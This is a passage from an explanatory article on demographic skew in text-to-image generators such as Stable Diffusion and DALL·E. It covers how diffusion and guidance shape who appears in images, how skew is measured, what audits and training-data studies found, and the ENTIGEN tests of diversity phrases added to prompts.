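# Demographic skew in text-to-image models and the use of prompt modifiers to counter it

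## How a text prompt becomes a picture of a person, and how skew is measured

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include OpenAI's DALL·E series, the openly released Stable Diffusion and the image tools in Google's Gemini. Many prompts ask for a person without stating gender, age, ethnicity or skin tone. These prompts are underspecified, so the model has to supply the missing traits, and it tends to supply the same ones repeatedly. Demographic skew is the gap between the mix of people a model depicts for an underspecified prompt and a stated reference mix. Since 2022, companies and researchers have tried to narrow that gap by changing the prompt, usually without changing the model itself.

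### From "a doctor" to an image

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out the design of the Stable Diffusion family of image generators in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. *What the DAAM* (2022) summarises the three parts that turn a prompt such as "a doctor" into a picture: a language model that encodes the words, a network that removes noise, and a decoder that produces the final pixels.

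A text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers that steer image generation. In Stable Diffusion the encoder is usually CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned pictures which words and images go together. Its numbers for "doctor" therefore carry associations from those captions before any drawing begins. *LightFair* (2025) compared bias in the encoded text with bias in the finished images for six occupations, and found that the encoder introduced some bias and the noise-removing network then amplified it.

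The system then generates a grid of random numbers as a compressed stand-in for the image. Rombach and colleagues adopted this compressed form because working on full-size pixels takes far more computation. When the prompt and settings are fixed, only these random numbers differ between requests, so they account for any variety among ten pictures of "a doctor".

The network then removes the noise in small steps. At each step it estimates which part of the grid is noise, using the encoded prompt through cross-attention, which weighs the numbers for each word separately at each place in the image. The software subtracts part of that estimate from the grid and repeats the process. Forty steps is typical, and *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) used that setting for its headshots of people in thirty occupations. After the last step, the decoder turns the grid into a picture.

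A sentence can describe a doctor without specifying gender or skin tone, but a photograph of the doctor's face can hardly avoid showing both. The network learned from finished pictures, so each step moves the grid towards a finished picture with a particular face. The model has learned a probability distribution over images given the words "a doctor", and each run draws one image from it. Any attribute absent from the prompt follows the learned probabilities. If most training pictures captioned "doctor" showed light-skinned men, most draws will too.

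The unmarked default is the group that appears when the prompt names none. Captions seldom name this group. Nizam and Davis suggest that training captions for high-status jobs rarely label light skin explicitly, but more often label dark skin. Newer systems also have defaults. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prompted four generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony. All four drew a white couple.

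### Guidance strength

One setting deserves separate treatment because it can change the demographic mix with no change to the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with its conditioning information (in a text-to-image model, the caption) and, at random moments, with that information blanked out. The network can then make two predictions at every step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

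guided prediction = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

Here s is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans write the rule with a weight w, where s = 1 + w.) At s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and higher values pull the image harder towards the prompt. The usual defaults are 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2, a newer open model from Black Forest Labs.

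Ho and Salimans found that more guidance makes individual images better but the set of images less varied. This happens because, in the ideal case, guidance makes an image's probability proportional to p(image) × p(prompt | image)^s, where s is the guidance scale. This favours images from which the prompt is easiest to guess. Suppose a model draws men and women equally often with no prompt, and draws 60% men for "a doctor" at s = 1, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If gender is the only feature that affects how easily the prompt can be guessed, the odds at scale s are 1.5^s to 1. That gives 69% men at s = 2 and about 95% at s = 7.5.

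Real samplers follow the ideal only loosely, and the measured shifts are smaller. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. On FLUX.2, the difference between the highest and lowest share of women averaged 15.9 percentage points. They split the total gap from the reference mix into model bias, which is the gap at one chosen scale, and guidance bias, which is the change in a group's share when the user moves to another scale. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different skews simply because they used different guidance scales.

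Some remedies work on this stage alone. In *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, Um and Ye (2024) attribute much of the concentration on common kinds of image to guided samplers, and report that steering towards rarer kinds often also counteracts demographic bias. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) chose the starting noise more carefully and recovered some of the variety that strong guidance removes. It measured variety in general, so it doesn't show that the people in the pictures became more mixed.

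### Where the prompt can change

Between the user's keyboard and the noise-removing network there are five places at which someone can alter the request.

| Point of change | What happens to "a doctor" |
|---|---|
| The user | The user types "a female doctor" instead. |
| Appended words | The provider's software adds a word such as "female" after the user submits the prompt. |
| Prompt revision | A language model automatically rewrites the prompt before image generation, for example as "a middle-aged woman in a white coat in a bright clinic". |
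| System prompt | Standing instructions tell a language model how to interpret or expand the user's prompt. |
| Encoded prompt | Software adjusts the text encoder's numbers, or inserts learned numbers that match no ordinary word. |

Only the first of these is sure to be visible to the user. Prompt revision and the system prompt often go together, since the model that rewrites prompts usually has standing instructions for doing so. But a system prompt can also affect the image without any rewriting. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) describes generators such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image, in which a full language model encodes the prompt. The system prompt and the user's words enter that model together, so changing the system prompt changes the numbers the encoder produces, even if the user's prompt is still "a doctor".

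A change at the last point requires no added wording. Kim and colleagues, for example, subtract the encoding of "female" from that of "male" to get a direction, then shift the encoding of the blank prompt along it. Guidance subtracts the prediction made from the blank prompt, so shifting that prompt's encoding towards one gender pushes the picture towards the other.

Two kinds of wording can be added to a prompt to counter skew. An attribute modifier names a demographic attribute, such as "female" or "with dark skin". A diversity phrase asks for variety without naming a group, such as "irrespective of gender". Anyone using attribute modifiers has to decide how many pictures get each one, because sending "a female doctor" a hundred times should produce a hundred women, which is also a skew. With a diversity phrase, the mix depends on the model. A portrait of one person can't itself be diverse,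 so the phrase can only work by changing the odds of who appears in each picture, and it doesn't specify by how much.

Modifiers don't always work. Dai and colleagues report that Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation" and still drew a man in every sampled image for "a woman mover helping with relocation". In scenes where the model's default was strongest, prompts that named the stereotyped attribute succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts that named the opposite attribute.

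A modifier's effect may also spread to other people, objects or traits in the picture that the user did not intend to change, which is called attribute leakage. Park and colleagues give the example of "a female civil engineer", which often produced white women with blonde hair, although the prompt mentions neither race nor hair.

### Labelling the people in the pictures

To measure skew, researchers run the same prompt many times with different random noise. They then label the person in each picture by demographic group, which is the weakest step, and compare each group's share with a reference mix.

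Some teams pay people to label the people in generated images by demographic group, but most use software, according to *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 36 papers. One common tool is a classifier, a program that sorts images into fixed categories. Many teams use FairFace, a classifier trained on labelled photographs of faces. CLIP can also classify images, by checking whether each one more closely matches a text about a man or a text about a woman. The other common tool is a question-answering model, which answers questions in words about the person in an image. *BiasIG* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a question-answering model on the FairFace photographs. It describes its automated pipeline as a practical approximation that can't replace expert judgement when images are ambiguous or show several people.

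A classifier can be very accurate and still misstate the skew. If 90% of a set of pictures show men, and the classifier labels 97% of men and 97% of women correctly, it will count 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.03 = 87.6% men. Women will then appear to make up 12.4% of the set instead of 10%. When the error rate is the same for both groups, a skewed set always appears more balanced than it is, which makes the generator look fairer.

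In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label thousands of generated faces to test how much classifier errors affect measured skew. A gender classifier with about 97% accuracy misestimated a group's share by 4.98% of its true value. For Stable Diffusion, with CLIP as the classifier, the error reached 9.14%. Both errors are larger than the 2.35% improvement reported for one earlier debiasing method. Most of the error can be corrected if one knows how often the classifier mislabels each group, and Teo and colleagues' correction cut the 9.14% to 0.05%. They also found that near-synonyms such as "a person" and "one person" can give markedly different skews, so a measurement applies only to the exact wording of the prompt.

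When a question-answering model labels the images, the size of the measured skew depends on how readily the model commits to an answer. Dai and colleagues had two models, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4, label the same pictures with a stereotyped attribute, its opposite, or neither. The two chose opposite attributes for only 0.8% of images, but GPT-5.4 answered "neither" far more often. As a result, Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52.5% of the pictures from neutral prompts and GPT-5.4 in 37.0%, though the skew ran in the same direction under both. On a separate 0-to-5 rating of how stereotyped each image looked, Qwen3-VL and a third model, Gemma-4, correlated with human raters at 0.76 and 0.78, which is respectable given that the raters correlated with one another at 0.65.

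Automated measurement can fail. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tried CLIP scores and a language-model judge on pictures of girls, found that neither described the images faithfully, and used human annotators instead. People disagree too. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) used two classifiers and human annotators, and still had to discard 3.5% of images because of unresolved disagreement about gender and 6.7% because of disagreement about race.

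Skew is hard to measure for traits that don't show reliably in a picture. Dai and colleagues found that sexual orientation, nationality, disability and socioeconomic status were too hard to draw or recognise for a low measured skew to mean anything. Even gender, in this literature, means perceived gender presentation, because a synthetic person has no gender identity. Only 6 of the 36 papers in Wan and colleagues' survey considered more than two genders.

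### Skin tone and race

Skin tone is easier to measure because it is visible in the image. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the Fitzpatrick scale in 1975 to estimate how skin responds to ultraviolet light. It has six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and critics say too few of them describe dark skin. Ellis Monk designed the newer Monk scale, which has ten shades, to better cover the range of human skin.

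Nizam and Davis measure skin tone with software that crops each image to the face, computes the Individual Typology Angle (a number derived from the lightness and yellowness of the skin) and converts the angle to a Fitzpatrick type. For most results they merge the six types into light (I–II), medium (III–IV) and dark (V–VI). They repeat the analysis on the Monk scale and get consistent results. They acknowledge that lighting, artistic style and failures to detect a face can distort the reading.

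Human labels have a different weakness, since annotators may not all judge the same thing. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) found that photographers tended to judge the skin as it appeared in the image, while some dermatologists tried to work out the tone of skin hidden under clothing.

None of this measures race. Racial and ethnic categories are social and vary between countries, and each includes people with a wide range of skin tones. Wan and colleagues hold that race and ethnicity can never be inferred from an image, and criticise papers that use the terms interchangeably with skin tone. But official statistics count people by race or ethnicity, so a researcher who knows what percentage of a country's doctors are Black still doesn't know what percentage of pictures should show dark skin. Nizam and Davis therefore use race labels in some prompts,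 where the statistics require them, but measure only skin tone in the results.

### Target distributions and the deviation score

Researchers judge the outputs against a reference mix called the target distribution. The most common target gives each group an equal share. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) defines bias as any departure from half men and half women. Park and colleagues compare their results with a uniform mix but acknowledge that the right mix depends on context. Other targets follow workforce statistics for the occupation, or the population of a country or the world. Nizam and Davis let the user set the target because people disagree about which one is fair.

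Once a target is set, one number can summarise how far the images are from it. Let p_i be the share of images that show group i, and q_i the target share for that group. The deviation score is the sum of (p_i − q_i)² over all groups, and it is zero when the shares match the target exactly. Nizam and Davis use this formula but call the result "alignment error", a name easily confused with the alignment scores described below.

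Suppose 100 pictures of "a doctor" show 80 people with light skin, 15 with medium and 5 with dark. The table shows how far this split is from equal thirds and from an invented workforce in which 70% of doctors have light skin, 20% medium and 10% dark.

| Skin tone | Share of images | Equal thirds | Squared gap | Invented workforce | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.80 | 0.333 | 0.218 | 0.70 | 0.0100 |
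| Medium | 0.15 | 0.333 | 0.034 | 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| Dark | 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.080 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| Deviation score | | | about 0.33 | | 0.015 |

The same hundred pictures can look badly skewed or nearly right, depending on which of the two targets they are compared with. If the target were 30% light, 45% medium and 25% dark, they would score 0.38, slightly worse than their score against equal thirds.

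The score doesn't show the direction of the skew, so 5% light and 80% dark would also score about 0.33 against equal thirds. Against equal shares, its maximum is 0.67 for three groups and 0.83 for six. Because of chance, even a generator that gave three groups equal odds would score about 0.013 on average with fifty images, the number Nizam and Davis made per prompt and setting, so small differences between low scores on a single prompt mean little. Other studies use different measures, such as percentage points away from half women or a discrepancy scaled from 0 to 1, and their figures don't convert directly to this score.

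A prompt change that reduces skew may still spoil the picture, so most studies also measure prompt alignment and image quality. An alignment score measures how well an image matches its prompt, often by using CLIP to compare the two. Image-quality ratings, from people or from models trained to predict people's preferences, cover how realistic or attractive the image looks.

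## What plain prompts return from Stable Diffusion, and why

Researchers have studied Stable Diffusion more than any other image generator because they can run it on their own computers and search its training images. These come from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. When a prompt describes a person only by job, the early versions usually produced smaller shares of women and Black people than the job's actual workforce contains. Later versions have not steadily improved. The training images account for much of the skew, and the image-generation process adds to it.

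### Two early audits

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, generated 100 images for each of ten occupations with the prompt "A photo of the face of", followed by the job. They used CLIP to match each image to the group of real portraits it most resembled, with the portraits grouped by their subjects' self-described race and gender. CLIP classified 99% of the software developers as white, while 56% of US software developers identified as white. It classified every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant as a woman. Race also varied with job status, with most cooks classified as non-white and most chefs as white, although US cooks are more likely than US chefs to identify as white.

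Some of Bianchi and colleagues' prompts described a person without naming a job. "A poor person" and "a thug" produced faces with dark skin, while "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. The researchers deliberately chose striking cases, so their examples show what the model can produce, but not how often ordinary users would see it. Their labels also depend on CLIP, whose text encoder guides Stable Diffusion, so the two may share some errors.

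In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid assigning a gender or ethnicity to people who don't exist. They began with 68 prompts that named these traits, combining 17 options for ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or "person". Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 made 2,040 images from these prompts, and software sorted the images into 24 clusters of similar-looking people. The team then had the three systems draw people in 146 professions, with no gender or ethnicity in the prompt, and matched each picture to a cluster.

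A cluster has no inherent gender or ethnicity, but the wording of the prompts that produced its members is known. The largest cluster accounted for 40.1% of the profession pictures, and its members came mainly from prompts for white people that said "man" or didn't specify gender. The four clusters in which "woman" was most prominent together accounted for 25.5%.

Luccioni and colleagues then ranked the professions by the share of women in the US workforce and split them into fifths. The table compares that share with the percentage of pictures in clusters associated with "woman".

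| Professions | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Fifth with the most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4's percentages were close to the workforce figures at both ends of the table and 11 to 15 points lower in between. These percentages approximate the share of women, since some pictures of women may have been assigned to other clusters. The pattern for race was similar. Black people make up 22.1% of the US workforce in the fifth of professions with the most Black workers, but clusters associated with "Black" accounted for 16.8% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4.5% of those from DALL·E 2.

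The two audits disagree about DALL·E. When Bianchi and colleagues prompted it with occupations, it produced a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features, which they credited to safeguards that OpenAI had not fully disclosed. Luccioni and colleagues found DALL·E 2 the most skewed of the three systems they tested. They used it through OpenAI's API and could not check whether OpenAI was altering their prompts.

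They also tested eleven popular models that other developers had made by training Stable Diffusion further. The mix of people varied by model, and a model could do better than the others on gender without doing better on ethnicity. So a figure for "Stable Diffusion" may not hold for the variant someone has installed.

### Prompts written against the stereotype

Bianchi and colleagues tried to override the default in several of their worst cases by asking for something else. When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the pictures still showed people with darker skin, now with features such as blue eyes. Pictures of "a white terrorist" often showed the same long beard as pictures of "a terrorist".

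Prompts about houses had the same problem. "An African man and his fancy house" produced a simple hut or a broken structure, and so did the version with "mansion". "A wealthy African man and his house" put the man in a suit, but the house was still a hut or a broken structure. A Google Images search for an African man and his mansion did find a suitable photograph, so the web that supplied the training pictures contained such scenes.

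Adding "from diverse cultures" to the prompt produced more varied images of software developers and flight attendants, but images of "exotic" people and "terrorists" kept the same stereotyped features. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model treats "diverse cultures" as cultures other than white American ones, but they did not test this.

They concluded that better prompts cannot solve the problem. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that some associations in an early version of Stable Diffusion were strong enough to override a plain instruction. They showed sample pictures and described what most of them looked like, but they did not count how often each modifier worked or compare kinds of modifier. Gender words are much more reliable than these examples suggest.

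### Later versions

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, half historically held mostly by men and half mostly by women. They used five neutral prompts for each occupation and generated 20 pictures per prompt with each version, 8,000 in all. They labelled the pictures with DeepFace, a face classifier.

| Version | Men (%) | Average distance from half men, half women (points) | Average shortfall of women against the US workforce (points) | White people (%) |
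|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 56.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3 | 31.5 | 27.6 | 57.1 |
| SDXL | 81.0 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 60.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1 | 29.1 | 20.4 | 62.0 |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew the fewest men overall, but its pictures of a typical occupation were no closer to an even gender split than those of version 1.5. It drew mostly women for seven of the ten jobs historically held mostly by women, compared with two to four in the earlier versions, and 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88%. The overall balance improved partly because the model matched men and women to stereotyped jobs more consistently, so the upgrade looks better when measured against workforce shares than against an even split.

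The widest gaps included those for social workers and scientists. In Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures, 22% of social workers were women, compared with 82% in the US workforce. Women made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures, compared with 48% of US scientists in the official category that Gupta and Brown used.

These numbers warrant some care. In the ten jobs that mostly women have held, women's share of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures was 41 percentage points below their share of the workforce, whereas Luccioni and colleagues had found its predecessor within four points in the professions with the most women. The two studies used different jobs, wordings and ways of labelling, any of which could have affected the results. To check DeepFace, one of the two authors looked at 50 pictures and agreed with its labels on 48. Gupta and Brown also made SDXL's pictures at 512 × 512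 pixels, although its developers designed it for 1024 × 1024, which may partly explain its poor results.

Evidence from a different set of occupations supports the same conclusion about newer models. Kim and colleagues measured how far the share of women in the images was from half, using the least balanced guidance setting for each occupation. The average distance was 32.5 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 43.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 44.3 for FLUX.2, where 50 would mean that every occupation was all men or all women.

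### The training pictures

The training data is a likely cause of the skew. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label about 200 million people in a collection of 400 million web images. The software labeled 42% of them as men and 35% as women. For the rest, it found no clear gender or found several people together. About 28% appeared white, roughly four times the share who appeared Black, the next largest group. More than half gave no clear visual sign of race or ethnicity.

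Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether these pictures predict what a model generates. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles and personal traits, they found the training captions that contained the word and calculated the share of women in the matching pictures. They compared this with the share of women in pictures that Stable Diffusion generated for the same word, aiming for 100 usable pictures per word. In a straight-line fit, the share in the training pictures explained 64% of the variation between words in the share in generated pictures for version 1.1, and 63% for version 1.4.

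That link is strong for such a simple measure, especially since both versions were trained on a larger LAION collection than the one Girrbach and colleagues labelled. The researchers could not establish the same link for race because too few pictures of non-white people came with the relevant words.

OpenAI has tested on its own models whether changing the training images changes the output, which a correlation can't show. While preparing DALL·E 2, it built classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data. It set them to miss as little as possible, and they removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. To see the effect, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data produced more men than women, and the model trained on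 the filtered data produced almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It hypothesized that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. OpenAI published no counts for the CEO pictures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The ratio of "woman" to "man" in the captions fell by only about 9%, which seems too little to turn a male majority into nearly all men. The filters may have removed an unusually large share of women in business settings, or a later stage may have magnified a small change.

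OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the surviving pictures more weight in training. It trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the full data or the filtered data. If a type of picture was four times as likely to come from the full data, each surviving example counted four times. This brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" back to within 1% of their original values, and the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. The reweighting removed the skew that filtering had added but left the original skew in place.

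The test shows that filtering can add skew, but not that it did so in Stable Diffusion. Luccioni and colleagues note that developers also filter web collections for pictures that software rates as attractive or safe for work. They warn of unintended effects but did not measure any.

### Captions and apparent amplification

A model that faithfully reproduces skewed training pictures will be skewed too. It may also exaggerate the skew, which researchers call bias amplification. Comparing its output with the workforce can't show whether it does, because pictures on the web may already misrepresent who does a job. A generator could therefore differ sharply from the workforce without adding to the skew in its training data.

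Preethi Seshadri, Sameer Singh and Yanai Elazar made the comparison with the training data in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They chose 62 occupations and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation they also sampled 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the job. CLIP labelled the gender of the person in both sets, and they measured the difference like this:

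amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. In the paper's engineer example, G is 10% and T is 25%, which are 40 and 25 points from an even split, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. Amplification averaged 12.57 points across occupations, excluding those that leaned towards men in one set and women in the other.

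This first comparison is flawed because the prompts never mention gender, while 59.5% of the sampled captions do. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Women in jobs where they are unusual therefore tend to have captions such as "young female mechanic", while captions that say just "mechanic" mostly describe men, the assumed default.

Among pictures of engineers, women appeared in 40% of those whose captions stated a gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. A model that exactly reproduced the share of women in the second group would draw 10% women for a plain prompt. It would seem to have amplified the skew by 15 points if its output were compared with all the pictures together, 25% of which showed women.

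Seshadri and colleagues therefore made the captions and prompts more alike, one step at a time.

| What they compared | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Short prompts with all captions naming the job | 12.57 |
| Short prompts with captions that state no gender | 8.66 |
| Short prompts with the captions closest to them in meaning | 6.76 |
| Short prompts with the closest captions that state no gender | 4.35 |
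| Captions used as prompts, all captions | 0.68 |
| Captions used as prompts, only those that state no gender | 2.05 |

The third comparison accounts for differences in meaning between training captions and prompts. Captions with the word "president" include presidents of companies and sports teams, but Stable Diffusion usually responds to the short prompt with a head of state. The comparison therefore uses a language tool to select the 500 captions for each job that most resemble the prompts.

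In the last two comparisons, the model generated images from the training captions themselves, and these were compared with the original training pictures. The figure of 0.68 makes the model look less skewed than it is, because when a caption stated a gender, the model drew that gender 98.41% of the time, which left little room for any skew of its own. The figure of 2.05, for captions without a stated gender, is a better test of that skew.

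So most of the apparent amplification came from comparing captions with prompts that were unlike them, but some remained. With the closest matching captions, it averaged 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for those beginning "A portrait photo of", and the second result was statistically significant. Even the two small figures at the bottom of the table were significantly different from zero. In these averages, occupations that became more balanced also offset others that became less so.

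Someone who types a short prompt gets the same skewed default whether the model introduced the skew or learned it, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. If most of the skew comes from what plain captions leave out, rewriting the captions before training could help, and Seshadri and colleagues suggest trying that. Their figure of 98.41% is also encouraging for attribute modifiers, though it is likely to be the best case because it applies to captions that the model had probably seen and that contained plenty of other detail.

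### The text encoder

Seshadri and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from the CLIP encoder, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. *MoESD* (2024) examined the encoder directly, comparing the encodings of occupations in two versions of Stable Diffusion. One used OpenAI's CLIP and the other used OpenCLIP, a version that outside researchers trained on public data. Both encoders clearly separated jobs associated with men from jobs associated with women, before any image was generated.

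That shows where gender information is present, but the network that draws the picture might not use it. *LightFair* tested this by adjusting the encoder to reduce the difference between genders, and the pictures also became less skewed. The encoder therefore causes some of the skew, though its share is uncertain.

CLIP's text encoder may not be a separate source of skew, since much of what it contributes probably also comes from web captions. Girrbach and colleagues examined a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M and found that the share of women in the training images paired with each word explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's gender associations, depending on which photographs they used to probe it. The language models that encode prompts in newer generators can add skew of their own.

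### Guidance and the number of steps

Stronger guidance can also enlarge a majority, so it may account for some of what the captions leave unexplained. Kim and colleagues compared weak and strong guidance for 25 occupations, each in four wordings. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance enlarged the majority in 96.2% of cases where men hold most of the jobs in reality, but in only 39.6% of cases where women do. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

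Kim and colleagues attribute this to the blank prompt, which seems to lean towards women in both models. Guidance pushes away from the blank-prompt prediction, so it favours men. To test this, they shifted the blank prompt's encoding towards "male". The gap between the boosts for men and women fell from 3.8 points to 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2. The blank prompt therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap in Stable Diffusion 3 but less than half in FLUX.2.

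In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained small models on pictures with a known skew. In one set of faces, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The models' pictures were less skewed than the training set with weak guidance and few steps, but more skewed with strong guidance. The same simple labels were used in training and in generation, so mismatched captions cannot explain the added skew. Small models, at least, can therefore amplify the skew in their training data, depending on the settings.

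The number of noise-removing steps also affects the skew. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the steps from 6 to 250. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, which cut the share of women from about one in twenty to about one in eighty. Ratings of image quality stopped improving long before the skew stopped growing. Roos and colleagues think that the small errors from taking few steps push some pictures away from the most common results and towards rarer ones, but they have not tested this explanation.

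### Scores that predict what people like

Developers often train a generator further with a reward model, a program that scores pictures. Many reward models learn from people's choices between images to predict which one people would prefer. If a reward model gives higher scores to pictures of one group, training with it could make the generator depict that group more often.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the reward scores on three fast generators, two of them related to Stable Diffusion. They first searched for random starting noise that led a generator to draw a chosen kind of person, such as an Asian woman, from the plain prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then gradually adjusted the noise to raise the reward score, keeping the prompt and the generator the same. If the scores measured only quality, the picture should have improved while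 the doctor remained an Asian woman.

With a reward model called HPS, 89.2% of the pictures that began with a non-white person ended with a white one, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP, which was not trained on people's preferences. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the pictures of women into pictures of men. In existing sets of closely matched pictures, HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest even for unflattering words such as "dishonest".

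This is good evidence that the scores push images towards particular groups. It is weaker evidence about the generators people use, because Abdel Magid and colleagues changed the starting noise and did not retrain a model. It is plausible, but still a conjecture, that preference training has skewed any released version of Stable Diffusion. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that several reward models also gave attractive faces higher scores. CLIP, from which many of them were built, did not show this pattern, which suggests that the preference came from the human raters.

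Alignment scores have the same problem. In *Bias Begets Bias* (2024), CLIP scored pictures of male medical workers higher than pictures of female ones for the prompt "doctor", and lower for "nurse". A generator that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5% higher than one that drew a balanced mix. A prompt change that produced more female doctors could therefore lower the alignment score even if every picture still showed a doctor.

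## The ENTIGEN experiment on phrases that ask for diversity

The simplest way to counter a skewed default is to add a phrase to the prompt saying that anyone can hold the role. For example, "A photo of a lawyer" becomes "A photo of a lawyer if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of ...". Users can add such a diversity phrase in any generator that accepts text, without deciding how many pictures should show women. But the effects of these phrases have varied widely between models.

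### The prompts and the score

Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, ran the first systematic test of phrases that ask for diversity. Their prompt set, ENTIGEN, contains 246 prompts about 25 professions, eight things a person can wear, such as a suit or makeup, and three wedding subjects (bride, groom and wedding). Each plain prompt has several variants with an added phrase about gender, skin colour or culture. For comparison, one or two variants add a moral statement unrelated to these traits, such as "if honesty is the best policy". If those statements changed the mix of people just as much, the change could not be attributed to the request for diversity.

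The team tested three models: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two small public models in the style of OpenAI's DALL·E, called minDALL·E and DALL·E-mini. Each model made nine pictures per prompt. The team used CLIP to label gender for all the professions and wearable items. Human annotators, three to a picture, labelled gender and skin colour for doctors, police officers and three of the wearable items, and sorted all the wedding pictures into Western and non-Western. CLIP's skin-colour labels matched the annotators' only 67–78% of the time, so the team did not use CLIP to label skin colour.

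They summarised the labels in a diversity score:

diversity score = sum of |a − b| ÷ sum of (a + b)

For gender, a and b are the numbers of men and women in the pictures for one profession, and the sums run over all professions. Suppose the nine doctors are eight men and one woman, and the nine nurses are two men and seven women. The gaps are 7 and 5, and they add up even though they favor different genders, so the score is 12 ÷ 18 = 0.67. Despite the name, a lower score means more diversity, and 1 means that each profession had only men or only women. With nine pictures per profession, even a generator that gave men and women equal odds would average about 0.27 because of chance.

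### Results for gender, skin colour and culture

The table shows the gender scores for the 25 professions, as labelled by CLIP. X stands for the profession.

| Words added to "a photo of a X" | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "if all individuals can be a X irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "if all genders can be a X" | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
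| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The "irrespective" sentence lowered the score on all three models. On DALL·E-mini, however, the statement about compassion, which is unrelated to gender, lowered it more. The clearest evidence that the content of the phrase matters comes from Stable Diffusion, where both gender phrases reduced the skew and both unrelated statements increased it.

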